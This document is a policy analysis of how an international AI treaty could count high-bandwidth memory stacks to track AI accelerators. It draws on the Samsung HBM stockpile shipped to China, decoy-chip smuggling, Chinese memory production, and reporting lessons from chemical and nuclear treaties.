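The gap is large compared with Huawei's shipments. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts those at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025. Even if an Ascend 910C were only half as fast as an H100, 487,500 of them would equal almost two quarters of shipments at that rate.

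The units are also confusing. AI Frontiers calls the 7 million Chinese units "dies", but its arithmetic works only if they are complete stacks. Seven million individual DRAM dies, at eight to a stack, would make 875,000 stacks and fewer than 80,000 working chips. A treaty would have to define the unit, because otherwise a company could declare a true number that inspectors misread by a factor of eight.

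### Stacks that nobody can account for

After an auditor fills in every term of the balance, including the number of finished accelerators the plant declares, some stacks may still be missing. The number missing is the unaccounted-for quantity. Nuclear inspectors make the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the result "material unaccounted for".

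The meaning of a difference depends on the form of the material. Plants that process plutonium handle it as liquid and powder, which they have to weigh and sample, and every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kg could be missing without anyone being sure. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Finished fuel assemblies are solid, numbered objects that inspectors can count, so the expected difference is zero and even one missing assembly must be explained.

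Like nuclear fuel assemblies, HBM stacks have individual serial numbers, so an auditor can compare lists as well as totals. Every stack on the memory maker's shipping list should appear exactly once at the packaging plant, whether in stock, among the returns, in the scrap or inside a package. If someone removed 1,000 stacks and replaced them with others, comparing the lists would reveal the swap even though the totals still agreed. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for AI treaties should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA verification does, because making tampering impossible is too much to ask. A list of serial numbers would meet this standard because it would show which stacks were missing, though it could not prevent their removal.

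Broken stacks are the weak point in this count because a plant could overstate how many it had lost. In the worked example, a plant with a true yield of 96% could declare 90% and hide 6,750 working accelerators among its supposed failures. To prevent this, the treaty body could require the plant to keep failed packages until inspectors had counted them, since each would still contain eight numbered stacks. Plants have had no reason to keep failed packages from earlier years, so a count of past production would depend on yield estimates and be less exact than a count of new production, even if the memory makers had kept perfect records.

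A crude version of this balance has already picked up large purchases by Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's HBM was used each quarter by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the supply was unaccounted for, worth about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Chinese companies were buying heavily that quarter, ahead of American restrictions. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3–1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the unaccounted-for supply. In the following quarter, the unaccounted-for share fell to 15%.

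Epoch AI warns that the remainder also includes memory bought by smaller chip designers, stock held by other companies and errors in its model. Epoch could not have identified the Chinese purchases from the remainder alone, but Samsung's customer list would have shown them.

### How small an error would a treaty need?

A 1% error is as much of a problem in a count of stacks as in a count of chips. If the memory makers ship 40 million stacks in a year, a 1% error would be 400,000 stacks, enough for 50,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Seven B200s, which are just under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, contain 56 stacks. To notice that those were missing, auditors would have to account for all but about one stack in a million.

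The real number of stacks is probably higher than 40 million, which makes the problem harder. Epoch AI uses a figure of $35 billion for the 2025 HBM market. Even at $20 per gigabyte, the top of its price range, and 36 GB per stack, that would be nearly 50 million stacks. Lower prices or smaller stacks would mean a higher count.

Statistical estimates of yield and stock cannot come close to this precision. Serial numbers might achieve it, but only for new stacks and only if every packaging plant cooperated. A hidden cluster at the higher limit of around 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 44,000 B200s, which would contain about 350,000 stacks, or 0.9% of the 40 million. An auditor who could account for 99% of the memory would have a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

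### Comparison with outside estimates

Even an imperfect count of stacks would be a useful check on existing estimates of the number of AI chips, because its errors have different sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. An error in those prices would make the chip estimate wrong but would not affect a count of the stacks Nvidia received.

Nvidia's disclosures offer a check on how well this works. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwell chips (mainly B200s and B300s) by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only about 2% because the model's overestimate for Hopper partly offsets its underestimate for Blackwell. The Blackwell shortfall is 460,000 chips, or about 3.7 million stacks of HBM.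 Together, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could have used their shipment records to show whether those chips existed.

Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million GPUs, but he counted the two processor dies in each package separately, so the figure meant 3 million packages. A reader who took it to mean 6 million packages would expect 48 million HBM stacks instead of 24 million, a mistake that would quickly be clear from the memory makers' records.

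Epoch AI has its best evidence for Nvidia. Most of its other 90% confidence intervals are wider, with the upper end about twice the lower. For Google's TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, it estimated 441,000 chips, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000. Amazon's Trainium2 is even harder to estimate. The estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* rests mainly on two data centers with about 1.3 million of the chips, and on the assumption that these are perhaps half of those deployed. If the true share were 40%, there would be 3.25 million Trainium2s, and if it were 60%, about 2.2 million. At four HBM stacks per chip, the difference is more than 4 million stacks, which would be easy to see in the memory makers' deliveries.

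Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Voronoi's figures imply that the five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are therefore probably H100-equivalents too, and the number of physical chips would be lower. Multiplying 20.2 million by eight would then overstate the number of stacks.

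Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. At that rate, total quarterly shipments would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Google's 2 million would be 22% of that, the same share as at the end of 2025, so the figures are at least consistent. If all 800,000 of Google's chips used eight stacks each, as the TPU v7 does, they would have needed 6.4 million stacks, not counting those lost in packaging. The memory makers could compare that with the number they delivered for Google's chips, whether they invoiced Google or Broadcom.

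Small differences between estimates of who uses the world's HBM can amount to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes 69% to Nvidia, 8% to Google, 7% to AMD and 6% to Amazon, leaving 10% for everyone else. TrendForce's figures, which Epoch cites, are 68%, 9%, 10% and 8%, leaving 5%. In a $35 billion market, that 5-point difference is about $1.75 billion. At $15 per gigabyte and 24 GB per stack, it would buy nearly 5 million stacks, enough for about 600,000 accelerators.

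## Which chips would the records miss?

The memory makers' records would miss accelerators built with another company's HBM and accelerators that use no HBM. They would include the memory in smuggled chips, but under the original buyer's name. They would also include sales made before a treaty if the companies had kept those records, though the memory could have been moved since.

| Gap | Would the memory maker's books show it? | Other evidence needed |
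|---|---|---|
| Memory sold before the treaty | Yes, the quantity and the first buyer | Buyers' stock, packaging records, teardowns of finished chips |
| Makers outside the treaty | No | Those makers' own records, or estimates of their factory capacity |
| Accelerators without HBM | No | Records of logic die production, data center inspections |
| Diversion after delivery | Only the original delivery | Records of distributors, packagers and server vendors, serial numbers |
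| False records | Not if the maker took part | Records of customers, packagers, banks and customs, physical inspections |

### The Samsung stockpile

Reuters reported the Chinese stockpiling of Samsung HBM on August 6, 2024, in a story that Dawn reprinted as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). According to its sources, Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more since early that year, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. Demand was mostly for HBM2E, two generations behind the most advanced HBM at the time. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. Reuters did not give the number of stacks and said the volume was hard to estimate.

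The United States announced the controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. The plans had leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect, which according to IFP gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM.

The estimate of 13 million stockpiled stacks appears to come from SemiAnalysis, which published it in April 2025 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Five months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributed 11.4 million of the stacks to direct supply from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement. It attributed the rest to other suppliers and shipping routes.

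The 13 million stacks include 11.4 million bought directly from Samsung, 4.4 million before the final month and 7 million during it. The other 1.6 million arrived in other ways. AI Frontiers instead describes 6 million Samsung stacks before the final month and 7 million during it, which gives the same total but probably counts the 1.6 million from other sources as Samsung's direct sales. Purchases by the Chinese customers on Samsung's list should therefore add up to about 11.4 million stacks, not 13 million.

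An independent estimate is roughly consistent with this. Wang wrote in *Export Controls and HBM* that China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, while Chinese chips accounted for only about 1% of the HBM used worldwide. Both figures could be right if most of the memory was stockpiled. But Wang wrote just after the announcement, so the estimate could not have included most of the final rush.

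Even perfect sales records would not show how much of the stockpile is left. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C model. If all the others were 910Bs, with four stacks each, the finished chips contained about 7.9 million stacks. Huawei would have used 8.3 million stacks to make them at a packaging yield of 95%, or 11.2 million at 70%. That leaves between 1.8 million and 4.7 million for other Chinese chip designers and storage. To narrow this range, a treaty body would need Huawei's packaging records and a count of the stacks in its warehouses.

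### Memory shipped inside decoy chips

The controls applied to loose HBM but not to HBM already packaged with a processor, as long as the processor was slow enough. Patel, Nishball and Xie reported that companies were using this gap to keep supplying China. By their account, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, CoAsia Electronics, shipped HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company. Faraday had another company, SPIL, package the memory with a cheap processor, then shipped the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory and use it in AI chips. The exports were technically legal. CoAsia's revenue jumped in early 2025, which was one public clue to the trade.

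By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, because revenue had returned to normal. They warned that other smuggling might continue, and later reports suggest that it did. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, June 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices and partners in third countries, and that some intermediaries were shipping partly assembled products from which the memory could be recovered.

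In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarized a report by The Information that smugglers were using decoy processors and routes through Hong Kong. Huawei was also telling some clients to find their own HBM. If clients do this, Huawei's purchase records will no longer cover all the memory in its chips.

### What quarterly declarations would have shown

Suppose each memory maker had been required to declare its HBM deliveries by customer within 30 days of each quarter's end. The table compares what Samsung would have declared with what became public.

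| Quarter | Declaration due | Likely contents | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | End of April 2024 | Rising deliveries to Chinese customers | August 2024 |
| October–December 2024 | End of January 2025 | At least 7 million stacks for Chinese customers | April 2025 for the overall total, September 2025 for the final month |
| January–March 2025 | End of April 2025 | Possibly a jump in deliveries to one distributor | Mid-April 2025 |

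The first declaration would have reached a treaty body about three months before Reuters' report. The one covering December 2024 would have been much more precise than anything public at the time, but too late to stop the rush. Seven million stacks, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses, would already have left Samsung. Monthly declarations would have been late too. A treaty body could have reacted in time only if Samsung had been required to give notice before shipping. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice for moving AI chips, and the same rule could apply to HBM.

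The declarations might not have named Huawei either. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the analysis firm TechInsights found HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix in an Ascend 910C. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after American controls in 2020. Reuters' sources listed Huawei among the buyers, while SemiAnalysis describes other Chinese customers passing the memory on to it. If SemiAnalysis is right, an accurate declaration would have shown how much HBM went to China, but not that Huawei was collecting it.

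For the decoy chips, Samsung's books would probably have shown an ordinary sale to its distributor, and the declaration would have come about two weeks after SemiAnalysis published its findings. The declaration could still have been useful, because Samsung's records would have shown how many stacks were involved, while the distributor's revenue was only a sign of a problem.

A material balance at the packaging plant would not have revealed the scheme, because every stack that arrived left in a package. An auditor would have had to ask why such a slow processor needed such expensive memory, and whether any customer had tested and approved the combination. Serial numbers would help later, because if an inspector in China opened an Ascend chip and found a stack that the packaging plant had recorded inside a different product, the mismatch would show that someone had moved it.

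### Chinese HBM production

A treaty that covered only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss any HBM that CXMT makes. Other Chinese companies are also trying to make HBM. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that the flash memory maker YMTC is developing the vertical connections needed to stack DRAM, and Huawei has its own HBM program.

Forecasts of Chinese output for 2026 have varied widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks. AI Frontiers later estimated 7 million.

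In June 2026, Wang and colleagues estimated CXMT's HBM capacity at about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. They assume that 35% of the DRAM dies and 70% of the assembled stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25%. If capacity grew steadily during 2026, CXMT could process around 210,000 wafers that year. If each wafer holds roughly 500 dies and each stack uses eight, that would be about 3 million working stacks, enough for 400,000 accelerators before packaging losses.

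Actual output is probably lower. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. But Huawei was already shipping its own HBM without naming the source, so these estimates may miss some production.

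Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. How much this adds to a global count depends heavily on yield. Suppose the three large makers ship 40 million stacks a year, have a 70% yield and report every stack correctly. If CXMT uses 12% of the wafers, it adds about 1.9 million stacks at a 25% yield, or about 5.5 million if it matches the large makers' 70%. An outsider who knew exactly how many wafers CXMT processed, but not its yield, could be wrong by 3.5 million stacks, or about 440,000 accelerators.

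This error would all be in the estimate for China. The treaty body might know the number of American accelerators quite well but have only a rough idea of how many China could build with memory it makes itself, which would be a serious problem for an agreement between the two countries.

Huawei's designs could also make it harder to convert stack counts into chip counts. The company plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the memory Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that does not follow the JEDEC standards. Inspectors might then be unable to read its serial numbers with ordinary test equipment, and would need Huawei's specifications to know how many stacks each chip uses.

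The best solution would be for China to join and for CXMT to declare its HBM on the same terms as the other makers. Without that, outsiders would have to estimate production from factory capacity, equipment purchases and financial filings. For example, CXMT's stock listing documents indicate that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, which supports the view that it made very little HBM that year.

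### Accelerators without HBM

Some chips can do AI work with other kinds of memory. Gaming graphics cards use GDDR, a fast memory mounted on the circuit board around the processor, and phones use a low-power type called LPDDR. The American companies Cerebras and Groq have built accelerators that keep data in memory on the processor itself.

Patel and colleagues argue that GDDR and LPDDR are too slow for modern reinforcement learning on the leading language models, or for serving those models to large numbers of users. This is because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, processes many words at once and depends more on calculation speed. Chips without HBM could therefore be more useful for pretraining, which counts toward the MIRI draft's FLOP limits like any other training.

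The memory makers' records would be little help in finding accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all sell these types of memory, but most of it goes into ordinary products, and a sales record would not show which few shipments ended up in AI clusters. A treaty body would need production records for the logic dies, because every accelerator needs at least one, whatever memory it uses.

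Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data center chips, but say that a government or large company collecting them in bulk would be conspicuous, and that inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample went to ordinary consumers. Their argument is fairly convincing for a treaty aimed at the largest clusters. The exemption would work less well under the MIRI draft, because a few dozen top gaming cards could exceed its limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

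### Chips that change hands after delivery

Smuggling finished chips is a larger known problem than smuggling loose memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

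If the median is right and all the chips were H100s, they contained 3.3 million stacks of HBM. The memory makers' records would list every stack as a normal delivery for Nvidia. A worldwide chip count based on those records would still be correct, but a breakdown by country would put too many chips in the United States or Southeast Asia and too few in China.

Server vendors are closer to the final owner, but a buyer can deceive them too. The Wire China reports that a company called Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries in several countries. Lenovo says that it made a standard domestic sale in the United States and that the buyer falsified its identity and paperwork.

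Smugglers may also delete evidence from their own records. In another American case, according to court records, one participant allegedly told another to delete all references to China from their communications (Fortune, 2026). An auditor who looked only at documents might find nothing wrong, so someone would have to check whether the chips were where the buyer claimed.

### Governments that want false records

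In the Lenovo case, a private buyer deceived the seller. Huawei similarly used shell companies to buy more than two million logic dies from TSMC, according to IFP. TSMC could have recorded the quantity correctly and still had the wrong customer on file. A treaty would also have to deal with governments that want the seller itself to lie.

Governments may be able to press memory makers to falsify their records. For example, a government could ask one to leave a military order out of its declaration, or to list working stacks as scrap. Aarne and Petrie raise the same problem for chip records in a paper about secure components that would let a chip prove how its owner has used it. They expect a treaty to start with a census of existing chips, drawn partly from chip makers' records. They warn that the census could not rule out secret government data centers, partly because governments may be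 able to make companies falsify records.

China would have reasons to suspect this. Micron is American, SK Hynix and Samsung are based in a country allied with the United States, and all three already restrict their sales to China because of American rules. China would be relying on these companies to reveal how many chips its main rival had. Wang notes that several Chinese industry groups warned after the December 2024 controls that American chips were "unreliable". Officials in Beijing might well consider American figures unreliable too.

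Washington would have similar doubts about Chinese declarations. CXMT says it has no controlling shareholder, but Wang and colleagues point out that state investment funds together hold more than 30% of it. They think its ownership structure may be meant to make it look more independent. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) reports allegations, which Huawei denies, that Huawei controls at least 11 chip factories through state-owned fronts, including a joint venture to make DRAM. If the allegations are true, CXMT's declaration could be accurate and still leave out a large part of China's HBM.

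The main reply to both sides is that a false declaration would have to match many other records. Suppose the United States wanted to hide 100,000 stacks that Samsung had delivered for Nvidia accelerators. Samsung would have to change its production, shipment and payment records. TSMC would have to hide the stacks' arrival and about 12,500 finished accelerators, and Nvidia would have to hide the purchase. Korean and Taiwanese customs might also have copies of the declarations. Each additional company or government involved makes a leak or a mistake more likely.

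This argument is strong when the supply chain is spread across South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, although China might worry that all three would cooperate. It is much weaker when the supply chain is inside one country. Huawei wants to make its own memory and logic dies and do its own packaging, so the Chinese government could eventually arrange a consistent set of false records with a single company. An American supply chain would have the same weakness if memory production, packaging and chip design all took place in the United States.

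In such cases, matching paperwork would prove little, so a treaty body would need evidence that the government could not easily control. Aarne and Petrie suggest random inspections of factories and data centers, backed by intelligence agencies that look for unexplained buildings, front companies and AI researchers who suddenly change their behavior. They think these methods could reduce hidden computing power to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

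## How well has trade reporting worked in chemical and nuclear treaties?

Existing treaties have had mixed results with trade reporting. Countries declare their trade in chemicals that could help make weapons every year, and in about 70% of the larger cases the exporter's figure disagrees with the importer's. The results are much better for the most dangerous chemicals, for which countries report each shipment separately. Nuclear inspectors have also used information from suppliers to uncover secret purchases, although in Iran's case the information came 12 years late.

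### Two reports of the same trade

Some treaties guard against false records through matched reporting. The seller and the buyer, or the exporting and importing countries, each declare the same transfer, and the treaty body compares the two declarations. This can reveal a transfer that only one side left out, but not one that both left out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member countries, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons, and only tiny amounts are traded, mostly for research and medicine. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider industrial uses. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics.

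Companies report their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to a national authority. The authority adds them up by chemical and partner country, then sends the annual totals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention. One "transfer" in the OPCW's count can therefore combine a year of shipments by several companies.

The table shows how often the two countries' totals disagreed. The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the later ones from the annual reports OPCW (2024) and OPCW (2025).

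| Year of trade | Transfers above the reporting threshold | Transfers that did not match | Share | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

*MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat higher share for 2023, 75%, and reports no year since 2017 with a share below 66%.

A mismatch means that the two totals differ by more than a set amount, not that chemicals have disappeared. The threshold ranges from 1 kg for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals to 30 tonnes for anything on Schedule 3, so two countries could disagree about 29 tonnes of phosgene and the OPCW would not count it as a mismatch. The annual reports also don't give the size of the mismatches, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the roughly 579,000 tonnes traded in 2023 was in dispute.

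Schedule 1 works differently because countries notify the OPCW of each transfer in advance. The sending and receiving countries both reported 28 of the 29 transfers for 2023, and nine of ten for 2022. These numbers are small, and people who handle nerve agents probably keep careful records. But the OPCW's ability to compare individual shipments must also help, since one mistake then affects only one shipment instead of a whole year's total.

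### Why the figures disagree

Many mismatches have simple causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing mistakes, liters entered as kilograms, and kilograms entered as tonnes. Commas can also cause confusion, because "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

Product definitions cause problems that are harder to fix. Several national authorities told Vestergaard and colleagues that a top cause of discrepancies was companies failing to recognize or report a listed chemical inside a mixture, such as a flame retardant. Countries also disagree about which mixtures count. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures containing more than 10% of a chemical, while the importing country uses a 30% threshold. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21 tonnes, so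 4.8 tonnes seem to be missing even though both followed the rules.

Two countries can declare different totals for the same trade even when they use the same reporting threshold. For example, if both ignore any company that trades less than 1 tonne, the exporting country could declare 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6 tonnes. The exporting country leaves out sales by small exporters, but the importing country counts them when the buyer is a larger importer.

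Timing, geography and permits also cause errors. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a mismatch in both years. Some companies report the country that paid for the goods, or one the goods only passed through, instead of the one that received them. Some national authorities declare the shipments they have permitted, and may not hear when a company cancels one.

Better customs codes have not solved the problem. Until 2017, many listed chemicals shared a code with unrelated products. OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) describes new, more specific codes for the 33 most traded ones. The share of mismatches was 66% for trade in 2017 and has been higher every year since. Some countries may have adopted the codes late, which could hide some of their benefit, but the codes cannot fix mismatches caused by different thresholds or dates.

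Correcting the figures is also slow. The OPCW receives declarations in the first quarter of the following year and notifies countries of mismatches in the summer, so a problem with a shipment from January 2023 might first come up in mid-2024. According to Vestergaard and colleagues, resolving it can then take several months to more than a year, and some countries never reply. That would be too slow for an AI treaty. If sales of AI computing power keep doubling every nine months, they would quadruple in the 18 months between the shipment and the first notice of a mismatch.

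To find errors earlier, Vestergaard and colleagues built a shared digital ledger in which the exporting and importing companies enter the same transaction. The ledger flags any difference before the figures reach a national authority, and it keeps the original entry when someone corrects it. Officials and companies tried it with 49 real chemicals but fictional countries and firms, so the test showed that the software works but did not measure how many real mismatches it would prevent.

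### Nuclear exports and suspicious enquiries

When nuclear material moves between facilities, even within one country, the IAEA matches the sender's report with the recipient's. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) reports that software matched 95% of domestic reports but only 25% of those on international transfers, and analysts had to match the rest by hand. A recipient may split a shipment into several batches or combine several shipments into one, so both sides' reports can be correct without listing the same items.

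The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) sets looser rules for equipment. It is the template for the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Annex II of the model lists, over 42 pages, the equipment and non-nuclear materials that countries must report, such as centrifuge parts and heavy water. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, the exporting country must declare what it exported, how much, when, and where the recipient intends to use it. The importing country has to confirm this only if the IAEA asks.

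This saves paperwork, but it means the IAEA does not routinely receive a second report. If it finds an inconsistency, it must first give the country a chance to explain. It can then request access to certain sites, where inspectors may examine production and shipping records. An HBM treaty could adopt this power of access almost unchanged.

IAEA analysts compare states' declarations with public trade statistics, as Mead describes in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*. They look for differences in quantities, dates, locations, and the names of suppliers and recipients.

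Since 2006, the IAEA has also sought information about failed attempts to buy sensitive goods. Tarvainen, who headed its trade analysis unit, explains in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that a secret nuclear program still has to buy such goods on the open market. Companies that receive a suspicious enquiry may refuse it, and their governments can pass the details to the IAEA. By the end of 2007, the IAEA had approached about 20 countries, and several were sharing details of refused enquiries and blocked exports. The program was voluntary. A committee had considered asking all member countries for such information but could not agree on any recommendations.

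Memory makers could similarly report buyers they turn away. Shipment records contain nothing about a buyer whom Samsung refused, even if that buyer then found another source. But memory makers turn away many genuine customers in a market as tight as that of 2026, so the useful reports would be about buyers who could not explain which accelerator the HBM was for, or who wanted it delivered to an address with no packaging plant.

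### Hidden purchases in Iran and Iraq

In 1991, Iran imported natural uranium without telling the IAEA. According to IAEA (2003), the supplier country confirmed the transfers only after repeated enquiries. Iran then acknowledged, when the IAEA asked, that it had received 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide, which it was storing at an undeclared laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* names China as the supplier and reports that Iran admitted using small amounts of the uranium gas in enrichment tests.

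The information came from a government rather than a company's records, 12 years after the delivery. If China had reported the export at the time and the IAEA had expected a matching report from Iran, the agency could have noticed the gap within months.

Company sales records played a larger part in exposing Iraq's biological weapons program. In the mid-1990s, United Nations inspectors learned from suppliers and their governments that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mix for growing bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, which needed only a tiny fraction of that amount. The inspectors essentially did a material balance, comparing imports with known uses, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. The suppliers' records had made Iraq's explanation very hard to believe, though they did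 not show where the missing growth medium was.

### Is HBM easier to match than chemicals?

HBM is easier to monitor than chemicals in some ways. The OPCW oversees more than 850 plants for Schedules 2 and 3 alone, while three companies sell nearly all HBM to a small number of buyers. Auditors can also count HBM stacks instead of measuring concentrations.

In other ways, HBM is harder to track than chemicals. A chemical's identity doesn't change, and OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) lists 2,236 chemicals with registry numbers that any company can look up. HBM has no equivalent registry. Each memory maker uses its own part numbers, a new generation arrives every couple of years, and some customers want custom versions. The international customs code for memory chips, 8542.32, also covers ordinary DRAM and flash memory, so the code alone doesn't identify a shipment as HBM.

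HBM also crosses borders at several stages of production, first as unfinished memory, then as stacks and finally inside accelerators. Adding up national exports could therefore count the same memory two or three times.

### Reporting rules for HBM

Most of the errors in chemical reporting could also occur with HBM. The table suggests a rule to prevent each one.

| Problem with chemicals | Equivalent for HBM | Rule |
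|---|---|---|
| Companies overlook a listed chemical in a mixture | HBM leaves a country inside a package with a cheap processor | Declare packaged HBM as well as loose stacks |
| Tonnes and kilograms get mixed up | One side counts dies and the other counts stacks | Count finished stacks and list their layers and capacity separately |
| Small sales fall below a threshold | A buyer splits an order among several distributors | Set no minimum quantity |
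| Goods are in transit at the end of the year | Stacks are in transit at the end of the quarter | Use one cut-off time and list the stacks in transit |
| Companies report the payer's country | An American designer pays for stacks delivered to Taiwan | Record the physical destination, with the payer in a separate field |
| Authorities declare permits instead of shipments | A company declares contracted volumes | Declare only stacks that have left the memory maker's custody |

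A common product definition should come first, because the other rules depend on it. It should describe the hardware, for instance as stacked DRAM above a certain bandwidth per square millimeter, which is roughly how American export controls define HBM. A list of product names would soon be out of date and would miss any custom HBM that Huawei develops. The definition would also have to set when unfinished memory counts as a stack. The final test at the memory maker's plant would be a sensible point, since the maker then knows how many stacks work.

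If both sides reported serial numbers, their lists would match even if the packaging plant had split a shipment or combined it with another. The treaty body could itself calculate national totals from the lists, so countries could not apply different thresholds or rounding rules. Such lists would be far more commercially sensitive than annual totals, so the treaty would need strict confidentiality rules for them.

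Without serial numbers, reported exports and imports would still differ widely during a rush of shipments, even if both sides used the same cut-off date. Suppose Samsung shipped its 7 million stacks for Chinese customers evenly through December 2024 and each took three days to arrive. Nearly 700,000 would have left in 2024 and arrived in 2025. With serial numbers, those stacks would be on a list of stacks in transit, and the treaty body could check in January that they had arrived.

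Buyers should report automatically, unlike importing countries under the Additional Protocol, which report only on request. Requiring advance notice of each shipment, as for Schedule 1 chemicals, looks manageable. If memory makers sold 40 million stacks a year in shipments of 10,000, they would send about 4,000 notices a year, or 11 a day.

The rules should also cover sales within a country, which the OPCW's comparison of imports and exports leaves out. CXMT's sales to Huawei, for example, may never cross a border. Matching records from two companies under the same government would be weaker evidence, however. Syria's chemical weapons declaration shows how long a false account can last when no independent party files records to check it against. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding facilities, warfare agents and munitions it had left out, and after more than ten years of work the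 OPCW still had 19 unresolved issues at the end of 2024.

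## How could auditors check the records without exposing trade secrets?

Auditors could count the world's HBM without learning what anyone paid for it, how well the memory makers' factories run or which products come next. They would need to know how many stacks each packaging plant received, and competitors and investors would pay a lot for that information. A treaty can restrict it to a few people, and encryption can restrict it further. Neither shows that the memory makers' original entries are true, so someone also has to compare the records with actual stacks.

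### Which data the count needs

Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft treaty. The simplest way to reduce that risk is to collect less data. The table lists the data from least to most sensitive, although companies would probably disagree about the exact order.

| Data | What a rival could learn | Needed for the material balance? |
|---|---|---|
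| Total stacks, by generation and capacity | The maker's market share | Yes |
| Stacks by customer | Who is winning which orders | Yes |
| Delivery sites and dates | Which plants a customer uses and when it starts production | Yes |
| Price | How far the maker will go in negotiations | No |
| Yield at the memory factory | Costs and technical problems | No, because the balance starts with finished stacks |
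| Roadmap | Customers' future accelerators | No, until volume shipments begin |

The balance also includes the packaging yield, but the plant doesn't have to declare that figure if inspectors count the failed packages. Prices can help auditors check quantities, because a payment should equal the number of stacks times the price per stack. An auditor could make that comparison in the memory maker's office and record only whether the figures matched.

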